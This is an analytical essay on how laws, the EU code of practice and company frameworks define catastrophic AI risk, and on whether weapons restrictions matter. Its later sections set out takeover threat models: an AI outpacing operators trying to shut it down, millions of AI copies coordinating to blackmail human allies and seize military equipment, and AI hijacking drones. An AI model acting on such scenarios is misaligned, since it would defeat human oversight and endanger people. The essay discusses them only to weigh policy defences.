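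California's legislators had hacking in mind when they passed SB 53. The law's opening findings mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" alongside biological attacks and loss of control, with no condition about oversight, but findings don't impose duties. California State Assembly staff described the law as much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have covered attacks on critical infrastructure for which a model gave precise instructions, so legislators had broader wording available.

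Two arguments for the narrower version also apply to biological weapons. When a person directs a computer attack, the police have someone to arrest, but the same is true when a person makes a biological weapon. Security staff need the same abilities as attackers to protect their networks, and vaccine researchers need much of the same knowledge as weapon makers. A third argument is that a pathogen may be more destructive than a computer attack, but the law already excludes harms below 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

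The wording also affects what the authorities learn. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, injuries that follow the theft of a model, and some cases where a model deceives its developer. The intrusion at the Mexican water utility would not have qualified, because a person directed it and nobody was hurt, although regulators could learn a lot from a near miss like that.

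### Harms that never amount to one incident

The size limits exclude some large harms as well as minor crimes. At GovAI's implied cost of about $140 per person per day, a blackout that left a million people without power for a week would cost $980 million, just under the limit. Much of that would be lost business, which may not count as damage to "property", although the laws include intangible property.

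The harm must also come from a single incident. If fraudsters used a model to steal $2 million from each of 1,000 companies, the total would be $2 billion, but no single theft would come close to the threshold. A campaign to influence an election is similarly hard to treat as a single incident, because it works through millions of small changes of opinion. It may also cause no injury or property damage, however much it affects the country.

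Dependence fits these definitions even less well. A supplier that threatens to switch off a country's hospitals unless it gets better terms may be committing extortion, but the laws count extortion only if the AI commits it unsupervised. They also exclude lawful activity of the federal government, so an order like the one that withdrew Fable 5 would fall outside the definitions as long as it was lawful, even if it caused serious harm abroad.

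### The European list of four

The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk", which Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) summarise in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* as effects that can spread at scale and affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society more broadly. The definition has no minimum number of casualties. Developers of general-purpose models that pose such risks must test the models, including by imitating attackers, and then assess and reduce the risks.

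The EU's code of practice gives priority to four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. These give developers something more specific to test for than effects on society, which almost any widely used technology has. Companies don't have to sign the code, but signing is one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria.

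The code defines cyber offence as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical systems. "Enabling" covers a model that a person uses as a tool, so the code avoids the gap that the state laws leave for human-directed attacks. A clumsy attack on one village's pumps might still be too small or too simple to count.

Harmful manipulation means enabling someone to strategically distort behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. This could cover a covert election campaign, but a developer would have to decide how much a model needs to contribute for it to count. The four categories don't make clear whether helping to fill fake news sites that get little response, like the French agency's, is a systemic risk or just a nuisance.

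The EU also considers computing power in deciding who has these duties, but its threshold is a tenth of the American states', and it can designate models below that threshold.

### How companies choose what to track

Company policies mostly start from capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability qualifies only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible.

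OpenAI defines "severe" harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Those thresholds are at least 20 times the states' threshold for casualties and at least 100 times their threshold for economic damage. A poisoning that killed 200 people would be a catastrophe under California law but would fall well below the threshold OpenAI uses to choose its categories. The company's safeguards might still prevent it, because a model that can help with a large attack can usually help with a small one.

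The state laws cover nuclear and radiological weapons, while OpenAI places both among its "Research Categories", capabilities that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet all the criteria. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code. It called the older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said that framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. Anthropic has also had two documents, a Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework, since it published the latter in December 2025.

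Regulators may be able to enforce less when a company splits its commitments between two documents. California requires a company to follow its published framework for catastrophic risks and to justify any material change within 30 days. If a company makes a broader promise only in its voluntary policy, it can probably withdraw the promise without giving the state a reason.

Here is how the main texts compare:

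| Text | Harms listed | Minimum size of harm | What the text relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by unsupervised AI; loss of control | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Computing power for models, a possible event for harms |
| EU AI Act and code | CBRN weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of control | No figure | Computing power or designation for models, broad effects for harms |
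| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Capability |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; automated AI research | No figure in its weapons thresholds | Capability |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research | "Severe", without a figure | Capability |

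### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion and Google DeepMind added it

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, also tracked persuasion, but the company removed that category in April 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how its models behave, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported the change as a decision to stop treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

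OpenAI published its five criteria but, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out, didn't explain why the excluded categories fail them. Persuasion most likely fails the last criterion, because opinions usually change slowly and can change back. That reasoning is reasonable for most propaganda but less convincing for an election, which takes place on a single day and can put a government in power for years.

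In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. It covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The company said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people. It could therefore at least try to measure the capability, as it later did for Gemini 3 Pro.

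In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but did not think it understood the capability well enough to make commitments about it.

OpenAI's measures fit the evidence on influence operations fairly well. Most fail because they reach few people, so finding fake accounts probably does more good than measuring how well a model argues. The disadvantage is that no test result on persuasion can delay a release under the framework, and OpenAI's investigators can act only after someone has misused its products.

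### CB-1, CB-2 and "Critical"

Companies also differ in how they divide a harm into levels. Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and now uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help more capable groups make novel weapons, which could do far more damage than past disasters such as COVID-19.

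The two levels cover different attackers as well as different weapons. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial is relevant to CB-1 because its participants were beginners who followed known methods. It provides almost no evidence about CB-2, which requires assessing whether a model helps experts do something new. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, even though it thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if run without safeguards.

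OpenAI calls its two levels High and Critical. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it hadn't yet released. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed a Critical rating, the company's first for any model.

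OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if, with suitable tools and access, it can discover new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. The safeguards then apply whether or not an attacker supervises the model. The states' definition has a similar phrase about human oversight, but it depends on whether anyone supervises the attack itself, which a developer can't know in advance.

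A Critical rating doesn't prevent a release. On 5 November, OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit flaws, and released it to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI says the model helped its researchers find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser and develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. The researchers reported hundreds of the flaws to the software's maintainers. A strict ban on Critical models would have kept these abilities from defenders as well as attackers, at least until another developer caught up.

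In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had begun to revise the framework and that its new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. That requirement gives the company reason to define its levels carefully, but also to define them generously.

### Four cases

The next table shows how each text applies to four kinds of misuse, assuming the model is large enough for the laws to apply and makes a real difference to the attacker.

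| Text | Help with a biological weapon | Human-directed attack on a water utility | Covert campaign to sway an election | Supplier exploiting a country's dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Yes, if the help is expert-level and the possible harm is large enough | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act and code | Yes | Yes, if the attack is large-scale and sophisticated | Yes, if it targets a large population | Not among the code's four risks; arguable under the Act |
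| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, if the capability could cause severe harm | Not tracked; usage rules apply | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | No formal threshold in the May 2025 policy | No threshold in the May 2025 policy | No |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes, if the capability could cause severe harm | Yes, if the harm could be severe | No |

A "no" in the table means only that the law or policy doesn't require or promise an assessment of that harm. Companies also do voluntary work outside their frameworks, which they can stop at any time. Anthropic, for example, has published its investigations of influence operations.

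The texts agree about biological weapons because the harm is enormous, nobody defends it, and developers can refuse a narrow set of requests without making their models much less useful. They differ on the water utility because the same skills are used to protect networks and to attack them, and on elections because persuasion is an ordinary part of politics.

The last column is empty for a different reason. The possible attacker is the developer itself or the government with authority over it, whereas in the other cases the developer is supposed to prevent misuse by somebody else. A company is unlikely to write a threshold for its own extortion, and such a threshold would be of little use. Competition law, contracts and a tested alternative supplier offer better protection. A broad reading of the EU Act might cover the effects on public health if a supplier cut off a country's hospitals,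 but the Act's duties would still fall on that supplier.

### The case for a short list

A developer needs to know what the law requires before it spends a large sum on training a model. California's law reflects this need. Officials who review each year which models and developers the law should cover must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that a definition applies to it, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The threshold "more than 50 people" meets these criteria much better than the phrase "society more broadly".

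A short list also leaves more time to test each harm. A team that can spend 40 weeks testing each model has ten weeks for each of four harms, but only five for each of eight. The harms added to a longer list may also be harder to test. Emmerson and colleagues rewrote questions from existing safety tests and had a person check whether the new versions still concerned the same harm. Overall, 83% of the sampled rewrites did, and the share was lowest for those about manipulation. If a small change of wording can turn a manipulative request into an innocent one, a developer and a regulator could easily disagree about whether a model had failed.

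A vague definition also gives officials wide discretion. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition that includes "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". Suppose a chatbot persuaded millions of people to stop eating meat. A butcher and an animal welfare campaigner would disagree about whether the change was unwelcome, and a government that could penalise the developer would have to take a side. Legislators have good reason not to let a safety regulator decide which changes in values are unwelcome.

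### The case for open-ended definitions

Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, want a broad definition because, they argue, company frameworks concentrate on advanced and sometimes futuristic capabilities and so neglect harm from current systems and smaller specialised tools. They say the frameworks also leave out long-term effects, such as the decline of democratic norms or large-scale discrimination. Their own first draft, in November 2024, covered only malicious uses of particular capabilities. They widened it after workshops with people from companies, universities, civil society and government.

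A list can also go out of date quickly. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, about six weeks before Anthropic disclosed the Chinese espionage campaign. The law distinguishes between AI that acts unsupervised and AI that a person directs, and that campaign had elements of both.

Legislators can amend a law's list of harms, but someone has to notice that it needs amending. California's yearly review covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not the definition of catastrophic risk. Officials can therefore recommend applying the law to more companies, but they have no duty to consider whether it lists the right harms. New York and Illinois did better by requiring their agencies to publish yearly reports, from 2028 and 2029 respectively, that can recommend any change to the law.

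A law could attach strict duties to a few well-defined harms and also require developers to search for others, publish what they find and explain what they decide to leave out. The strict duties would stay predictable, and someone would at least notice a new harm. The EU comes closest to this, with a broad definition in the Act and four priorities in the code.

### What reviewers found about excluded risks

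Companies rarely search for unlisted harms unless required to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria from established risk management. None scored above 10% for a process to identify new kinds of risk. Amazon, G42 and NVIDIA hinted that their testing might reveal new risks, but none of the 12 described a procedure for finding them.

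The reasons for leaving out known risks were nearly as weak. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining their exclusions. Cohere did explain why it rejected radiological, nuclear and autonomy risks, saying that studies of them lack mature methods and clear accounts of how the harm would happen. Critics can answer that reason with a better study, but they have little to challenge when a company leaves out a harm without comment.

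The overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. They are harsh partly because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. The reviewers also scored only what companies had written down, and their organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write G42's framework, which came third. The reviewers assessed the version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the standard is at least partly achievable.

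Companies can also weaken their thresholds when it suits them. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. The reviewers don't establish why xAI removed them. A company that can rewrite its own limits can avoid exceeding them, which is a strong argument for setting at least some thresholds in law.

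Listing a harm doesn't guarantee protection from it either. Emmerson and colleagues gave each developer's models safety scores out of 100 for the EU code's four risks, where higher is safer. On harmful manipulation, Google scored 37.4 even though Google DeepMind tracks that risk, while OpenAI, which doesn't track it, scored 55.4. These scores are a reason to check test results as well as policies, though they depend on which tests the researchers chose and measure how models respond to harmful requests, not how well a company monitors its users.

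From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies this as the first such requirement in any state. The auditor will check whether the developer has met its duties on frameworks and transparency reports. Those duties concern catastrophic risk as the law defines it, so a company could pass every audit without testing whether its model helps people attack a water utility.

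Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend much broader audits that would examine deliberate misuse of any kind, unintended behaviour, the theft of models and data, and "emergent social phenomena" such as addiction to AI. Auditors would look at the whole company, including its internal use of AI and how its managers make safety decisions. This would cover the human-directed cyberattack and some of the harm from personal dependence. Auditors might also notice a supplier preparing to exploit its customers, but only if the supplier, which would normally pay for the audit, let them see its commercial plans.

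## Are weapons restrictions worth having if AI can do harm without weapons?

Weapons restrictions are worth having when an attacker who can't get a weapon has to settle for something much less harmful. They achieve little when the attacker has an equally harmful alternative, which a capable AI system may provide. Restrictions could also help if people lose control of an AI system that they can stop only if it is unarmed. Some critics argue that restrictions can't save humanity from an AI that nobody can stop, because it wouldn't need our weapons, but that argument applies neither to systems people could stop nor to misuse.

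### What would the attacker do instead?

Substitution means that an attacker who is blocked from one way of causing harm switches to another. To see how much this matters, suppose 100 people each make one attempt with a weapon. A government then makes the weapon impossible to get, and all 100 switch to another means.

| Means | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm from 100 attempts |
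|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon | 10% | 1,000 units | 10,000 units |
| A poor alternative | 5% | 100 units | 500 units |
| A good alternative | 9% | 1,000 units | 9,000 units |

The restriction prevents 95% of the expected harm if the attackers have only the poor alternative to the weapon, but just 10% if they have the good one. It keeps the weapon out of reach equally well in both cases, so an official who checks only whether attackers can get the weapon will miss the difference.

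A more capable AI system can turn the poor alternative into the good one, which would cut the benefit of the restriction from 9,500 units to 1,000. But the same system may help people use the weapon. If it raised the weapon's chance of success to 40%, unrestricted attacks would cause 40,000 units of harm, and a restriction that pushed everyone to the good alternative would prevent 31,000 of them. Better AI can therefore make a weapons restriction more or less valuable, depending on whether it helps more with the weapon or with the alternative.

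The illustration probably makes restrictions look slightly worse than they are, because no attacker in it gives up. In practice, some attackers will give up, and others will make mistakes or attract attention while they learn a new method. But a restriction can also backfire if an attacker who preferred the weapon out of habit then finds something more destructive.

Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult, failed to make effective weapons from botulinum toxin and anthrax, partly because its anthrax was a vaccine strain. The sarin it released on the Tokyo subway was impure. The cult had money and determination but lacked knowledge. An AI system that corrected its mistakes might have improved all three weapons, so blocking help with only one would have done less good than blocking help with all of them.

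Restrictions are most useful against weapons that have no close substitute, such as nuclear bombs. They do little against someone who wants to steal data or interrupt a town's water supply. The intruder at the Mexican utility, for example, used nothing that an input control would normally cover.

### Would an unstoppable AI need our weapons?

Lucas's proposal on LessWrong for a global agreement not to build intelligent killing machines started an argument about human extinction. The critics' case has four steps:

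1. If an AI uses weapons against its operators' wishes, they will try to stop it.
2. If they eventually succeed, some people survive, so this AI was not the kind that could kill everyone.
3. If they can never stop it, the AI is so capable that it could have obtained weapons by itself, or managed without them.
4. Giving an AI weapons therefore never decides whether humanity survives.

The critics accept that access to weapons could decide how many people die in a smaller disaster.

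Their third step doesn't follow. If people fail to stop an armed AI, they might still have stopped the same AI unarmed. For example, suppose its operators need ten days to notice the danger and shut the system down. With weapons already under its control, the AI could defeat them in one day, but without those weapons it would need 30. Access to weapons then decides the outcome. If the AI could obtain its own weapons and win within five days, withholding ours would make no difference. In general, access is decisive only when:

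time to win with weapons < time people need to stop the AI < time to win without weapons

The critics are right that weapons restrictions would do little against AI systems powerful enough to win quickly by any route. As systems improve, they should need less time to win without weapons, and restrictions will matter for fewer of them. But unless progress is extremely sudden, developers will build less powerful systems first, and access to weapons could matter a great deal for some of those.

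Lucas's side replies that weapons can destroy whole cities in a day, while economic and social changes take months or years. A long covert operation is also more likely to be discovered. If investigators have a 5% chance of uncovering a plot each week, they have about a 74% chance of finding it within 26 weeks (1 − 0.95^26), compared with less than 1% in a day.

This is a good argument for restricting fast weapons, but time helps only if people recognise that something is wrong. One critic imagines an AI that gains economic power legally and gradually converts farmland to other uses, without anyone involved thinking they are helping to destroy humanity. The weekly chance of discovery might be close to zero, so even several years might not be enough for people to notice the threat.

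Weapons also don't always act faster than other means of causing harm. A pathogen can take weeks to spread, while the US order against Fable 5 cut off Anthropic's customers without notice or any weapon. It would be more useful to sort dangerous systems by how quickly they can cause irreversible harm than by whether people call them weapons.

Critics also point out that a nuclear attack would be an obvious warning, and people would probably then unite to shut AI systems down. An AI that planned far ahead might therefore avoid using nuclear weapons. But this reasoning doesn't apply to a malfunctioning system, or to a person who wants revenge and doesn't care what happens next.

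The critics' argument is weak when applied to human misuse. Terrorists with a good AI system are still people whom the police can stop, and preventing a disaster that kills thousands is reason enough to keep a pathogen from them. The critics have a better point about priorities, because work on weapons restrictions could take time away from research on controlling AI. But most diplomats who negotiate arms treaties wouldn't otherwise be doing that research.

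### An army of remote workers

Another argument supports the critics without assuming that AI becomes more intelligent than people. Suppose a developer trains a system that can do any job a person can do from a computer. Training the system takes far more computing than running one copy of it. By one estimate, the computing used for training could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be 5–10% of the world's working-age population and over 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves.

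The number depends on a simple ratio:

copies that can run for a year = computing used in training ÷ computing one copy needs for a year

With invented figures, if training takes 10^31 operations and each copy needs 10^15 operations per second (about 3.2 × 10^22 a year), the computation used for training could run roughly 300 million copies for a year. If training takes only 10^28 operations, the number is about 300,000, which is closer to the staff of a very large company than to the population of a country. The developer could later use the copies' earnings to rent computers and run more copies.

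If all these copies coordinated against people, they could recruit or blackmail human allies, rent property and servers in their allies' names, and eventually build or seize military equipment. The argument deliberately omits why AI systems would do this, so it supports the claim that they could win but provides no evidence of how likely they are to try.

It also gives a reason to keep weapons away from the copies. They would be vulnerable until they had somewhere to operate that people couldn't easily shut down, and they could defend it more easily if they already operated drones for an army. Without those drones, they would have to stay hidden for longer.

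This argument is about AI acting on its own. If the copies instead obeyed a dictator or the head of a company, that person would command the same workforce, and the danger would be misuse.

### Weapons that a hacker could take over

An attacker who can't buy a weapon might be able to hijack someone else's. The essay *If you are worried about dangerous AI* proposes a treaty banning both autonomous and remotely controlled weapons, because an AI system that was very good at hacking could take over either kind. In its example, an AI bombs the White House or the European Parliament, either because a malicious person told it to or because doing so would help it achieve another goal. The proposal therefore addresses both misuse and loss of control.

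The essay expresses the hope that a human pilot would refuse even a plausible order to bomb their own seat of government, a safeguard that a hijacked drone lacks.

The essay recommends that, if a treaty proves unrealistic, armed forces keep only a limited number of remotely controlled weapons and require people to arm them by hand. It also recommends making the most destructive weapons the hardest to operate remotely and never allowing remote control of nuclear weapons.

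Arming by hand seems the most practical of these ideas. If an army owns 10,000 drones but its crews have armed only 200, a hijacker can fire at most 200. Arming by hand protects less in wartime, when crews arm many more, but it would make a surprise attack in peacetime much smaller. Like taking a water utility's controllers off the internet, it makes the target less exposed no matter who the attacker is.

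A ban on remote control alone could make things worse. Armies can jam a remotely controlled drone's radio link, and an obvious response is to build drones that find their own targets. A drone without a radio link is harder to hijack in flight, though a hacker could still tamper with its software before launch. This is a good reason to include autonomous weapons in the ban, as the essay does.

A complete ban on either kind looks very unlikely. Both sides have used drones in the war in Ukraine, and neither has much reason to give them up first. The essay addresses this objection by also proposing weaker measures.

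### Cheap drones and accidental wars

Campaigners against autonomous weapons, including the Future of Life Institute, which organised a pledge against them, have other concerns that don't depend on hacking. One is that a single person without an army could use a swarm of small drones to kill a very large number of people. By one estimate, such drones might cost $100 each in mass production. If half of them failed and delivery doubled the cost, each death would cost $400, or $40 million for 100,000 deaths.

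This argument is about misuse, since a person chooses whom to attack. The estimate is speculative and takes little account of how the defenders would respond. The attacker would need 200,000 drones, which would be hard to build in secret. A treaty could discourage governments and arms companies from making that many. It would be much less effective against someone who adapted a few hobby drones, because the parts are cheap, common and useful for other things.

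Autonomous weapons could also cause an accidental war. They can save lives by replacing soldiers, but opposing weapons might react to one another unpredictably and too quickly for people to intervene. Suppose that using them in a conventional war would save 50,000 soldiers, and that a nuclear war would kill a billion people. Autonomous weapons would then cause more deaths on average than they prevented if they raised the chance of nuclear war by more than 0.005 percentage points (50,000 ÷ 1 billion).

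Nobody can measure such a small change in the probability of nuclear war. The same calculation would favour autonomous weapons if they made nuclear war very slightly less likely, so the disagreement is about whether they raise or lower the risk. The campaigners have a plausible reason to think they raise it, but the calculation doesn't show that they do. Each weapon might do roughly what its designers intended, so the danger is neither misuse nor an AI turning on its owners.

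Campaigners also see restricting autonomous weapons as practice for governing more advanced AI, because rival states would have to learn to agree on limits and trust each other to keep them. Efforts to agree on such limits have had little success so far.

### Limits on autonomous weapons in late 2026

There is still no global treaty specifically on autonomous weapons. Before a UN conference in Geneva in November, three campaign groups urged governments to spend one year negotiating a binding protocol that would ban some of these weapons and regulate others, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

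The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker agreement, under which countries will spend two years working on a possible accord (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). A group of government experts will recommend whether it should be legally binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had supported negotiations on a binding agreement. But the Geneva talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and makes decisions by consensus, so any party can block a proposal.

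Accounts differ slightly on who opposed binding rules. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays reporting by The Guardian, describes Russia as leading the opposition and the American delegates as hesitant but willing to look for a compromise.

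Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. That would avoid a Russian veto, but the treaty would bind only the countries that joined, so it would do little about the largest arsenals if their owners stayed out. It might still make these weapons less acceptable.

The United States and China have reached a much vaguer understanding. President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, which "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen notes that neither government has explained how this will work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military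 AI*, 2026).

The words "involved" and "major" could allow almost anything. Antena 3 reports that the US military hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of its war with Iran. One officer reviewing 1,000 targets over 24 hours without a break would have about 86 seconds for each. Many officers can share the work, but a rule that requires only a person's approval doesn't ensure that the person has time to notice a mistake.

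The US military is preparing to use more of these systems. In September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's AI and drone capabilities, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026).

### Who decides to launch a nuclear weapon?

The case for barring AI from deciding on a nuclear launch is unusually strong. A launch could kill millions of people before anyone had time to respond, and an AI would have few other ways to do so much damage so quickly. The restriction would also leave almost every civilian use of AI untouched.

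Some governments have publicly endorsed human control of nuclear weapons. India, which has nuclear weapons, told a UN disarmament committee in October that people should decide whether to use them, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls* (2026). In early December, ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026) reported that 75 states at a conference on the treaty banning nuclear weapons had called on nuclear powers to keep their arsenals fully under human control.

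The nuclear powers stayed away from that conference, so the states that control the weapons made no commitment there. Their absence doesn't show that they reject human control, since India was among them and had just endorsed it. The wider negotiations are also going badly. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports that the 2026 review of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty ended in May without consensus.

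Promises of human control are hard to verify because governments keep their nuclear command systems secret. These promises also leave open how much AI may influence the person who decides. A president with five minutes to respond to an AI system's warning of an attack might approve whatever the system recommended. Governments would also need to ensure that leaders had independent evidence and enough time to consider it.

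### What if the authorised user is the danger?

Most restrictions on AI and weapons are meant to stop outsiders, so they do nothing about a government or company that already has the strongest AI systems and permission to use them. A president could use AI to identify opponents and help stage a coup, and the head of an AI company could try to gain power over the state. Neither would have to steal a model, and the filters or refusals that limit customers may not apply to people who can remove them.

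This is a serious objection to relying on customer safeguards, but both approaches have partial answers. A capability-based assessor can test whether a model would help someone seize power, just as they would test whether it would help with a cyberattack. If it would, the company could require several people to approve any use of versions without safeguards, record what those versions are used for, and tell outsiders what its strongest systems can do. A chief executive who wanted help with a coup would then have to persuade colleagues or use a version with safeguards, which might refuse.

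These controls would work less well against abuses that look like ordinary office work. Monitoring dissidents might involve thousands of requests to summarise documents or match names, with no obvious reason for a model to refuse any of them. A government might also order the company to hand over the model or remove its safeguards, and the company's internal rules alone couldn't prevent that.

A weapons-focused assessor can answer that arms treaties, unlike rules for customers, restrict governments themselves. Limits on autonomous weapons could also protect people from their own rulers, who normally need soldiers to carry out their orders. If a coup needs the cooperation of ten commanders and each has an 80% chance of obeying, the chance that all ten obey is about 11% (0.8^10). Replacing eight of them with autonomous weapons would raise that chance to 64% (0.8^2). Real commanders influence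 one another, so these figures illustrate only the direction of the effect.

These limits depend on governments accepting them, and a government that plans to abuse its power has good reason not to. In countries where courts and legislatures can still restrain the government, national laws may be more realistic than a treaty. In the United States, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability, judgement and skills as the military adopts AI. Neither had passed by late November, according to Frudd.
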